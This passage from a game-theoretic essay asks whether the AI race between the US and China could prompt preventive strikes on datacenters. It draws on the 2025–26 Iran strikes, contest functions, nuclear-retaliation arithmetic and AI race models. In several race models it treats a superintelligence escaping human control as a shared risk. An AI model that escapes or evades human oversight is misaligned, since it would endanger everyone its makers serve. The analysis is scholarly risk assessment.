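With g = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, a delay of one period is worth 0.36 of a period's stake, a delay of five is worth about 1.5, and a permanent halt is worth 3.6. An attacker should multiply these by the chance that the strike works, then subtract something for the possibility that the victim tries harder afterwards, as Iraq did when it responded to the 1981 bombing by starting a secret uranium enrichment program.

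The attacks on Iran are the most recent test, and they are discouraging for anyone who hopes to end a rival's program from the air. Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. President Trump claimed that the attacks had obliterated the program, but *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported early intelligence assessments of a setback of only months. Other American and Israeli estimates ranged from one or two years to "several", according to The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran's Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel*. The most important target was about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade.

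The strikes also left the attackers with less information about Iran's nuclear program. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and in February 2026 told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", as PBS reported. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked again. After three months of war, the IAEA's assessment of the program had barely changed and the agency still could not establish what had happened to the uranium, according to Reuters (2026). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* quotes Iran specialist Ellie Geranmayeh as saying that the capability was "largely still there".

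Iran also shows that a preventive attacker needs to know little about its rival's intentions. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that Iran had been on the threshold of a weapon for more than a year before the June strikes, and that nobody had presented evidence of a decision to cross it. American intelligence agencies were still reporting that Iran was not building a bomb. As in Fearon's model, the rival's expected future capability was enough to motivate an attack.

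This may not fully apply to AI. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its attackers could risk a strike that delayed it by perhaps a year, and could repeat it. China or the United States could respond to an attack on a datacenter by destroying cities, though whether AI would undermine that ability to retaliate is a separate question. The delay might also be shorter, because bombing a computing cluster would leave the researchers alive and any copies of the models elsewhere intact. Similarly, the bombs that damaged Iran's enrichment halls left the fate of its uranium uncertain.

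### How fast AI could shift power

What matters is how quickly AI changes each side's odds in a conflict, which may differ greatly from how quickly AI improves. Improvement could be very fast. AI systems in 2026 do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, and if that research makes the next systems better at research, a lead of a few months might widen. Clark regards the speed of change as the deciding issue. If AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces at an ordinary pace, rivals will feel they have time to catch up, but if it can improve itself and change the military balance very quickly, preventive attack becomes more likely. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

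Fearon himself is much less worried. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that even after an AI system produces a brilliant design for a drone swarm, somebody has to build the factories, settle many small production choices, and persuade a military with conflicting internal interests to reorganize around the new weapon. He adds that economic growth no longer leads to conquest as it once did. North Korea has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Unless AI undoes that, he finds it hard to see how reaching AGI first could bring a sudden leap in military advantage.

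Several recent analyses suggest that a rival's gains from AI may be slower or smaller than its technical progress implies. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that armed forces need years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage, so a narrow lead in models means little militarily. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and that doing so might sometimes be unworkable. RAND (2026) adds that if damaging AI incidents become a persistent problem, the value of AI will depend on how much benefit is left after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption.

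How much this helps depends on how many years diffusion takes. Suppose AI raises the leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, and a period is one year. If the armed forces take ten years to absorb it, the odds move by 4 points a year, which is under the speed limit at any cost of war. If they take five years, the odds move by 8 points a year, and the declining state attacks if war would cost it less than 2.2 years' worth of the stake. Anyone who argues from the bureaucracy of armies that diffusion is slow therefore still has to show that it is slow compared with a limit of roughly 5 to 10 points a year.

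The case for slow change is weakest for cyber operations, because a government can put new software to use without building a factory. Fearon allows that an AI that could find and remove every foreign intrusion in its owner's networks, while disabling the enemy's command systems, might greatly strengthen conventional forces for a while, but he does not know whether such a capability is realistic. It is the most plausible source of a jump in military power within a single year, and a state whose armed forces had otherwise changed little could make that jump.

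Leaders will also act before anybody knows who is right. Suppose they think there is a chance z that the rival's odds will jump to 0.9 next year, and otherwise expect the odds to stay even for good. If war would cost one year's worth of the stake, attacking is the better choice when z exceeds 17 percent. If it would cost three years' worth, the threshold is 44 percent. Both thresholds are below 50 percent, so a cabinet could believe that rapid change is unlikely and still conclude that it should strike.

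There is a little evidence that beliefs work this way in practice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after the announcement of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. The participants were role-playing, with no real cities at risk, so the exercises are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its strength. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Planners would learn something from it, but a rival that heard about it might reasonably expect to be left alone for less time than it had thought.

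### Signs that the test is failing

The clearest sign is that a government starts to base its decisions on a date. German planners in 1914 expected Russia to complete its army program by 1917. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 before it could receive fuel, because bombing a working reactor would have spread radioactive material. When officials begin to say that a rival's lead will be permanent after a particular training run, they are treating a gradual rise as a sudden jump, however the technology is progressing.

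Protective measures can also create such a date. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant datacenters, which make attack less attractive once they are built. But a rival watching the construction can see that its chance of a successful strike will soon disappear. In Powell's terms, hardening is a shift in power, and it is safer when done early, before either side is far ahead, or slowly enough to stay under the speed limit.

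Another bad sign is that the leading side stops making concessions. In Fearon's account, a rising state keeps the peace by giving its rival more than the current balance of power requires while it is still weak, or by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, as the European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make matching territorial gains. A leader that tightens every restriction and describes its advantage as decisive is doing the opposite. It may be right that it is strong enough to do this, but its rival will have less reason to wait.

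## Estimating whether attack beats defense and whether retaliation survives

Applying the test for preventive war requires estimates of each side's chance of winning and the cost of fighting. The chance of winning depends on how decisive a lead in resources or technology is. Between nuclear powers, the cost of fighting depends mostly on whether the victim could still retaliate.

### Turning a lead into a chance of winning

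Economists who study conflict often write one side's chance of winning as

x^m / (x^m + y^m),

where x and y are the resources that the two sides commit and m measures how decisive superior resources are. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes the formula from the economist Gordon Tullock and compares it with a rival version. Equal sides always have even odds. For unequal sides, the stronger one's chance depends heavily on m.

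| m | 10 percent lead | 2-to-1 lead | 5-to-1 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

As m grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win, however small its lead.

These differences affect how fast a rival can rise without giving the declining state reason to attack. Suppose a rival that starts with equal power doubles its usable power in one year. Its chance of winning rises by about 9 percentage points if m is 0.5 and by 17 if m is 1. With the illustrative numbers from the preventive-war test, the declining state would accept the smaller rise if its losses from war equaled about three years' worth of the stake, but would accept the larger rise only if they equaled four. No measured value of m exists for a war fought with advanced AI, so it makes sense to try several values and check whether the conclusion holds.

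Decisiveness differs from the offense-defense balance, which can be included by multiplying the defender's resources by a number b. An old military rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack, so b is set to 3 here. An attacker with a 2-to-1 lead then wins 40 percent of the time if decisiveness, m, is 1, but only 23 percent if m is 3. More decisive weapons help whichever side is ahead after this adjustment, which may be the defender.

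In Hirshleifer's rival version, the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y))),

where k plays the part of m. With k at 0.04, a force of 20 beats a force of 10 about 60 percent of the time, while a force of 200 beats a force of 100 about 98 percent of the time. The ratio version gives both pairs the same odds. Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited open battlefields where both sides know everything, and the difference version suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

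The choice of formula also decides whether two unarmed rivals can stay unarmed. They can't in the ratio version, because even the smallest force would win the whole prize against an unarmed rival, but they can in the difference version. For example, if the prize is worth 100 and k is 0.04, the first unit of arms raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth no more than the unit costs. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* gives a full analysis of the difference version and finds that better weaponry often drives conflict and less often resolves it. The economist Sung-Ha Hwang points out that changing the formula can drastically change a model's results, and that researchers have not agreed on which one is more realistic. A forecast of war or peace that holds under only one formula therefore deserves little weight.

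### When rivals without a ruler can coexist

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when anarchy, in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them, can last. His examples include states, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals. He found that for anarchy to last, extra fighting effort must bring strongly diminishing returns (a low m), and each side's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive.

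In a simplified version of the model, both sides spend the same share of their income on arms, and the contest divides next year's income between them. An income lead of r to 1 then becomes r^m to 1 the next year. If m is 0.5, a 2-to-1 lead shrinks to 1.4 to 1 after one year and 1.2 to 1 after two, so the rivals drift back toward equality. If m is 3, the same lead grows to 8 to 1 and then to 512 to 1.

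High decisiveness also threatens the second condition, because it makes arming more worthwhile. In the ratio version, two equal rivals competing for a prize each spend m/4 of its value on arms. With a prize of 100 and m at 0.5, each spends 12.5 and has 37.5 left from its half. With m at 1.5, each spends 37.5 and has 12.5 left, so a side that needed 20 to survive would collapse without losing a battle. (These numbers are illustrations too.)

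The United States and China are both far above a survival minimum, so the condition to watch is the one on m. A state that could use its lead in AI to win resources, and then use them to extend its lead, would be in the case where a 2 to 1 advantage becomes 8 to 1.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one. When offense has a moderate advantage, states need heavy armaments to deter each other, and the wars that still happen are large. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. If AI gradually moves the balance from defense toward offense, states could therefore be worst off partway through the shift.

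### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that whether a technology favors attack or defense can change when both sides do more of the same thing. This finding is useful for analyzing AI, which in effect lets both sides search for more software flaws and operate more drones.

Their model of software has N flaws in the defender's systems. The attacker finds A of them, the defender independently finds and fixes D, and the attacker can use any that the defender missed. On average this leaves the attacker with

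A × (1 − D/N)

usable flaws. With 100 flaws in total, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that still work. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and once the defender has found them all, it has none. Equal growth in effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Ground invasions follow the same pattern. Suppose a front has ten points, each side can fit only one unit of force at each point, and an attacker needs twice the defender's force to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker can mass its force against a thinly held point, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. If each has two units, 1.2 get through. If each has five, the defender can hold every point and nothing gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if France and Germany had both spent twice as much before 1940, the defense would have done notably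 better, since cost was a significant reason France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, argues that attackers on critical infrastructure have the advantage because they need only one overlooked flaw, while defenders must patch them all. This fairly describes the early part of the curve, but it stops being true if defenders' tools become good enough to find nearly all flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws whoever runs them, which would also help the defender.

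Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that rising investment on both sides eventually favors defense, but that missile defense is a likely exception. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target and the defender fires two at every missile. Then 4 percent of missiles get through, which is an average of 0.4 if the attacker launches 10 and 40 if it launches 1,000. The defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors the way it can fill a front line with troops, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They were discussing warships, but the same arithmetic applies to nuclear retaliation, where deterrence depends on the missiles that get through.

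### What the cyber evidence of 2026 adds

The software model assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In 2026 finding flaws became much easier, and fixing them did not keep up. More than 100,000 flaws had entered the public record by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. In Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, the firm counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026).

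Suppose the defender fixes a share s of the flaws it finds. The attacker then has A × (1 − sD/N) usable flaws. If each side finds 90 of 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 when the defender fixes all the flaws it finds, about 50 when it fixes half, and 87 when it fixes 4 percent, roughly the ledger's share. If s is below one-half, more searching by both sides helps the attacker until no flaws are left to find. The ledger overstates the problem, since many of its entries may be recent and maintainers will presumably fix the dangerous ones first. Still, the speed of repair now seems to matter more to the balance than the quality of the search.

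*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) starts from the finding that more flaws exist than attackers have the capacity to exploit. By Clubic's account, the exploited share has stayed near 1.4 percent, though a steady share of a doubled total still means about twice as many exploited flaws. AI also adds to attackers' capacity. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

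This is good evidence that AI has made ordinary hacking cheaper, but much weaker evidence about attacks by one great power on another. Criminals choose poorly defended victims, while a state trying to disable its rival's command network would face some of the best-defended systems in the world. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance (2025)* notes that the balance can refer to spending, damage, coercion or incentives to attack, and questions whether it is useful to ask which side it favors. To judge a rivalry, we can ask the narrower question of whether an attack could reach the systems that retaliation depends on.

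A discovery in cryptography bears on that question more directly. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They named no algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit (*FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, December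 2026).

The episode shows that AI can produce a sudden advance in a field that governments rely on for secrecy. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), had listed broken encryption among the advances that could upset deterrence, because it raises the risk of forged messages and misread intentions. But two laboratories made the discovery at about the same time and told the American government first, and replacement standards already existed. A government that made the same discovery alone might keep quiet and exploit it until its rivals switched standards. Pruet and colleagues give a precedent for such secrecy. Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, and kept it secret for years before others published it.

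### Whether retaliation would survive

The number of warheads that would reach an attacker after its first strike is, on average,

n(1 − k)(1 − d),

where n is the number the victim starts with, k the chance that the strike destroys any one of them, and d the chance that defenses stop a survivor. With 200 warheads, k at 0.95 and d at 0.8, two would land.

An attacker needs to know how likely it is that even one nuclear warhead would survive its strike and reach a target. Suppose retaliation would do damage equal to 50 years' worth of the disputed stake. An 8 percent chance of retaliation then adds four years' worth to the expected losses from war. In the preventive-war example, that is enough to make a declining state accept any rise in its rival's power. If no surviving warhead can be intercepted, an attacker that must destroy 200 warheads one by one needs a 99.96 percent chance of destroying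 each to bring the risk below 8 percent. Against 20 warheads, it still needs 99.6 percent.

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains why advanced AI is unlikely to provide such odds. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time. That takes thousands of steps by sensors, missiles and people, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent. If it took 1,000 steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, all of them would work only 37 percent of the time. Planners would not know whether each step's true success rate was 99.9 percent or 99, because an AI would have to estimate it from simulations rather than past attempts.

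The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder at little cost. Suppose an attacker can fire at 200 targets, with a 95 percent chance of destroying each. Against 200 launchers, it leaves 10 on average. If the defender adds 200 convincing decoys, the attacker wastes about half its shots and leaves 105. A general can also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, which even a superintelligence could not predict. Fearon reports that Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues from theoretical computer science that combining all the sensor data for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer. An approximate answer might be good enough for most military purposes, but a disarming strike fails if it misses even one submarine.

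Defending against retaliation looks no easier. The American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s failed to produce a reliable shield against missiles, and Fearon notes that newer missiles can change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop warheads delivered in other ways. Russia has worked on an autonomous nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. Fearon adds that warheads could be smuggled, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

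The strongest case that AI will undermine deterrence concerns missile submarines. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. Fearon's answer to most threats is that the defender will adapt, but submarines take decades to replace, and a sensor breakthrough might come sooner. In a footnote, he cites a suggestion from his colleague Andrew Lim that worried governments could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai as a stopgap.

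The tenfold figure is a thought experiment, and even with better science, sensors would still have to be deployed at sea. Horowitz explains the worry that AI could combine drones, seabed sensors and other sources to track launchers and submarines almost in real time, but he also gives practical objections. Locating a mobile launcher isn't enough to destroy it, because it can move while the weapon is on its way. At 40 kilometers an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within about 17 kilometers of where it was spotted after 25 minutes. Even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would be hard to follow without a vast number of sensors and better batteries.

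AI should help hiders as well as finders. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, the old contest between them will speed up, with underwater drones that imitate submarines and fake images that confuse satellites. A lead might be brief and hard for either side to measure. That uncertainty could discourage a first strike, since an attacker could not trust its picture of the target, or it could drive both sides to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

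The 99.96 percent requirement applies when each warhead is a separate target. If one cyberattack on command systems could stop the order to retaliate from reaching any of the warheads, the attacker would need only 92 percent confidence in that attack. Fearon replies that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. He adds that the victim can keep its systems off outside networks and combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes held by sender and receiver. The cryptography findings of December 2026 make relying on encryption alone look less safe, but they don't affect the printed codes, which don't depend on a hard mathematical problem.

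Fearon seems right that no government could now be reasonably confident that a planned disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power would succeed. The argument is weaker for a state with a small arsenal and few ways to send it orders. Nuclear deterrence also protects some things better than others. Fearon compares war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk, so the side that cares more about the issue has an advantage that a larger army cannot cancel. A government will accept great risk to keep its capital but may not do so for a remote island, and Fearon expects that AI could help a state seize such marginal territory.

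He thinks a calm decision to attack is unlikely, but concedes that once war seemed near, better first-strike capabilities could add to the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that even an imaginary disarming capability could provoke a preventive attack if leaders believed in it. Estimates of how many warheads would survive are therefore reassuring only to the extent that both governments accept them.

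### Signs that the balance is tipping

New kinds of nuclear weapon can be a sign that a state has lost confidence in its old ones. Examples include Russia's autonomous torpedo and any hurried effort to put warheads on uncrewed vehicles that can stay hidden for months. These weapons may restore the ability to retaliate, but they remove people from the chain of control. According to the Modern War Institute, North Korea went further in 2022, when it announced that it would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

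Whether submarines could still retaliate depends on how quickly detection improves compared with how long it takes to replace or disguise a fleet. A sensor that works across an ocean, rather than in one strait where it is only a nuisance, would force a government to rethink its deterrent within a few years. For software, the share of newly found flaws that remain unrepaired after a month would be more informative than the number found, which rises when defenders search harder. That share matters most in military communications and the power supplies they depend on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding flaws may also help malicious actors exploit them, so a government that releases such a tool without the means to repair what it finds could weaken its own side.

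## Adding the risk of disaster that both sides share

The tests so far deal with damage that one state does to another. A superintelligence that escaped human control could ruin both states, whichever of them built it. This danger might make rivals more careful, as the fear of nuclear retaliation did, but that depends largely on what each government expects the other to do if it holds back.

### The first race model

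In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30 percent of the time. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

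If nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster among n teams is

1 − μ/(en),

or zero when μ is at least en. As an illustration, two bitter enemies with e = 1 and μ = 1 face a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five face 80 percent. If two teams are only half as hostile, the chance falls to zero.

More information makes this race more dangerous. If the two enemies learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team cuts corners when it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close behind. Learning that a rival has stopped should make disaster less likely, but Armstrong and colleagues don't model that. They also assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to one's bitterest enemy. Later models drop this assumption, which gives a state more reason to hold back.

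### Four possible worlds

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Uncontrolled superintelligence harms both states by C, which can be larger than 1. A state that races and wins loses control 15 percent of the time, but a state that pauses may still finish first and never loses control.

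The 15 percent figure is based on surveys of expert opinion. Between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on roughly this scale. These opinions are a reasonable basis for an illustration, but nobody has measured the risk.

The chance of winning comes from the difference version of the contest formula, with the capability gap divided by σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. When σ is large, neither a lead nor a sprint does much to decide who gets there first. Let r be the risk from racing, here 0.15, and L a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state will match its rival's pause if

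C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) / r − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ W × L × (1 − r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) / r − 1.

Comparing these limits for the two states gives four possible worlds. The table shows the range of C that produces each.

| Rivalry | Both race | Trust problem | Laggard races alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
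| Leader has an 88 percent chance, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| Level rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Never | Above 2.2 |

Suppose both governments think a disaster would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. Evenly matched rivals then have a trust problem, because each will pause only if it expects the other to. If one pulls far ahead, it can pause without losing much, but the one behind gains by racing to catch up. If both become less certain about what it takes to build superintelligence, so that σ rises to 0.2, evenly matched rivals both pause, because sprinting would gain them too little to justify the risk.

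When C is 1, evenly matched rivals race if the winner takes everything. If W falls to 0.7, perhaps because both become convinced that the loser would keep a working nuclear deterrent, they have a trust problem instead.

A riskier race has mixed effects. If r doubles to 0.3, level rivals will match each other's pause when C is only 0.6, but neither will pause alone unless C is above 21. The second threshold is so high because Roussel and colleagues use r for both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains by racing. If skipping safety work turned out to save little time, pausing alone would be much easier.

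Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C have risen since 2023. They cite open letters from researchers, the 28-country Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then created. This is decent evidence that concern has spread, but C measures the disaster relative to the value of winning. The progress that makes AI look more dangerous also makes it look more valuable, and if both estimates doubled, nothing in the table would change.

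### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Let V be the value of the AI, I the cost of deploying it, D the damage that a disaster would do to each state, and π the chance that the AI is safe. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

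πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while letting the rival deploy is worth

−(1 − π)D.

The expected damage is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the comparison. A state does better by deploying first whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy. A state that refrains from striking avoids the disaster altogether, so the damage counts fully against striking. The prize then has to be worth more than

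(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the thresholds are far apart.

| | π = 0.9 | π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying AI first, I/π | 1.1 | 2 |
| Nuclear first strike, (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 12.2 | 102 |

If an AI is worth 10 and has a 90 percent chance of being safe, deploying it has an expected payoff of −2 and letting the rival deploy has one of −10, so a state will deploy an AI it expects to do more harm than good. The upper threshold is also the value above which deploying AI has a positive expected payoff, and Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D rose to 1,000, the region would run from 1.1 to 112, because a larger disaster raises only the upper threshold.

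A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks its AI is two percentage points safer, deploying first reduces its expected losses by 2, which is more than the cost of 1, so it would deploy even an AI of no value to keep the rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one. Tan points out that the heads of several American AI companies have justified their own racing in similar terms.

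A Lowy Institute article for policymakers concludes that mutual assured destruction no longer deters, because everyone shares the danger but only the winner gains supremacy. Companies can end up in the same position. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the number of competing firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

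### What each side expects the other to do

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying soon, and just as dangerously, whatever this state does. Tan acknowledges this when comparing the model with that of Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice before a race begins. The assumption is easy to relax. Let u be the chance that the rival will deploy if this state holds back. Waiting then carries an expected loss of only u(1 − π)D, and deploying first pays when V is greater than

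(I + (1 − u)(1 − π)D) / π.

This equals Tan's threshold for AI when u is 1 and the nuclear threshold when u is 0. For the AI worth 10, deploying first is the better choice if u is above 20 percent. So the size of the disaster matters unless the rival is certain to deploy, but a government may deploy first even if it thinks its rival probably won't.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of the same problem. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it doesn't. If domination by China would be as bad as losing control, building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20 percent chance. A government concerned only with its own survival would build.

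Even so, Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They accept the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But they reason that the AI would then have to improve too fast for other states to respond, which would also leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. If they lost control, they would face a system able to defeat any army. So if the advantage is large enough to justify racing, the race is probably very dangerous.

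This is a good objection to treating the prize as enormous and the danger as minor. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, W and the risk of racing should rise together. But this does not show that the two sides will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for pausing alone. By the confidence formula for the stag hunt, restraint is then the better choice for a state that is more than 11 percent sure its rival will also hold back. In their example of the United States and China, the threshold is 90 percent. Restraint in a stag hunt can therefore be easy or very fragile, depending on the payoffs.

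*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the case for a stag hunt with simpler numbers. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and a disaster is worth −D, and p is the chance that the winner loses control. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

p > 1 / (1 + D).

If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough to justify restraint, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. The essay answers a commentator, Hunter Ash, who argued that AI cannot be deterred as nuclear weapons are, because a state can build bombs without using them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. Ash concluded that restraint would make sense only if the risk were well above 50 percent. His conclusion holds only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

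The 10 percent figure marks the point at which restraint becomes possible, and governments would need more than that to rely on it. With the same payoffs, the confidence a state needs is

(1 − p) / (pD).

With D at 9, a state facing a 10 percent risk must be completely certain of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. At a 20 percent risk it must be 44 percent sure, and at 50 percent, 11 percent sure. Equal rivals that can't check on each other must pass the stricter test of Chassang and Padro i Miquel, which requires this threshold to be below one-half. Here, that means the risk must be above 18 percent.

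These payoffs also explain why the essay and Tan disagree. In the original game's notation, with racing in place of striking, R − T is what a state loses by racing against a rival that has stopped, and P − S is what it gains by racing against a rival that is racing anyway. The size of the disaster affects R − T but cancels out of P − S. The essay compares R with T and Tan compares P with S, so both can be right about the same rivalry.

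The cancellation also requires that one side pausing alone doesn't reduce the danger. In a comment, the essay's author notes that this condition fails if the losing side's AI could also cause the disaster. If two racing states each have a 10 percent chance of losing control, the combined risk is 19 percent, and either state can cut it to 10 percent by stopping. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can reduce the risk because it may finish first and safely. A high enough C therefore makes both states pause whatever they expect of each other, which can't happen in Tan's model.

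### How shared danger affects sabotage

Two states can race without sabotaging each other's datacenters, so a model of racing does not show whether they will leave each other alone. Root models sabotage directly, starting with a single-round game that ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which usually helps cooperation. The last extension adds dangers from misuse, misalignment and proliferation that accumulate over time, and Root finds that these could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

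Suppose, for illustration, that restraint is worth 10 and sabotaging a restrained rival is worth 12. If sabotage also set off a reckless race that added a 3 percent chance of losing 100 in a disaster, its value would fall to 9, and restraint would become an equilibrium.

But if the rival is already racing recklessly, the danger becomes a reason to attack. Let k be the amount by which sabotage would reduce the chance of a disaster, for example by delaying a project until its owner had tested it properly. A state gains by attacking when

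kD > R − T.

With R = 10, T = 8 and D = 100, a side does better by sabotaging its rival if that cuts the chance of disaster by more than two percentage points. MAIM would turn this motive into a standing threat of sabotage. But an attack could also raise the chance of disaster, making k negative, if the victim rebuilt in a hurry and skipped more of the safety work.

Fear of a shared disaster therefore supports non-interference when both sides have slowed down, or when each believes that sabotage would make the other more reckless. It undermines non-interference when one side is racing and the other thinks it can safely slow its rival. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The players faced no real danger, so this is weak evidence about governments, but it fits their argument that a state racing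 for a decisive advantage invites attack.

### Whether waiting makes the technology safer

A pause helps only if the technology becomes safer in the meantime. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time t according to

π = 1 − e^(−λt),

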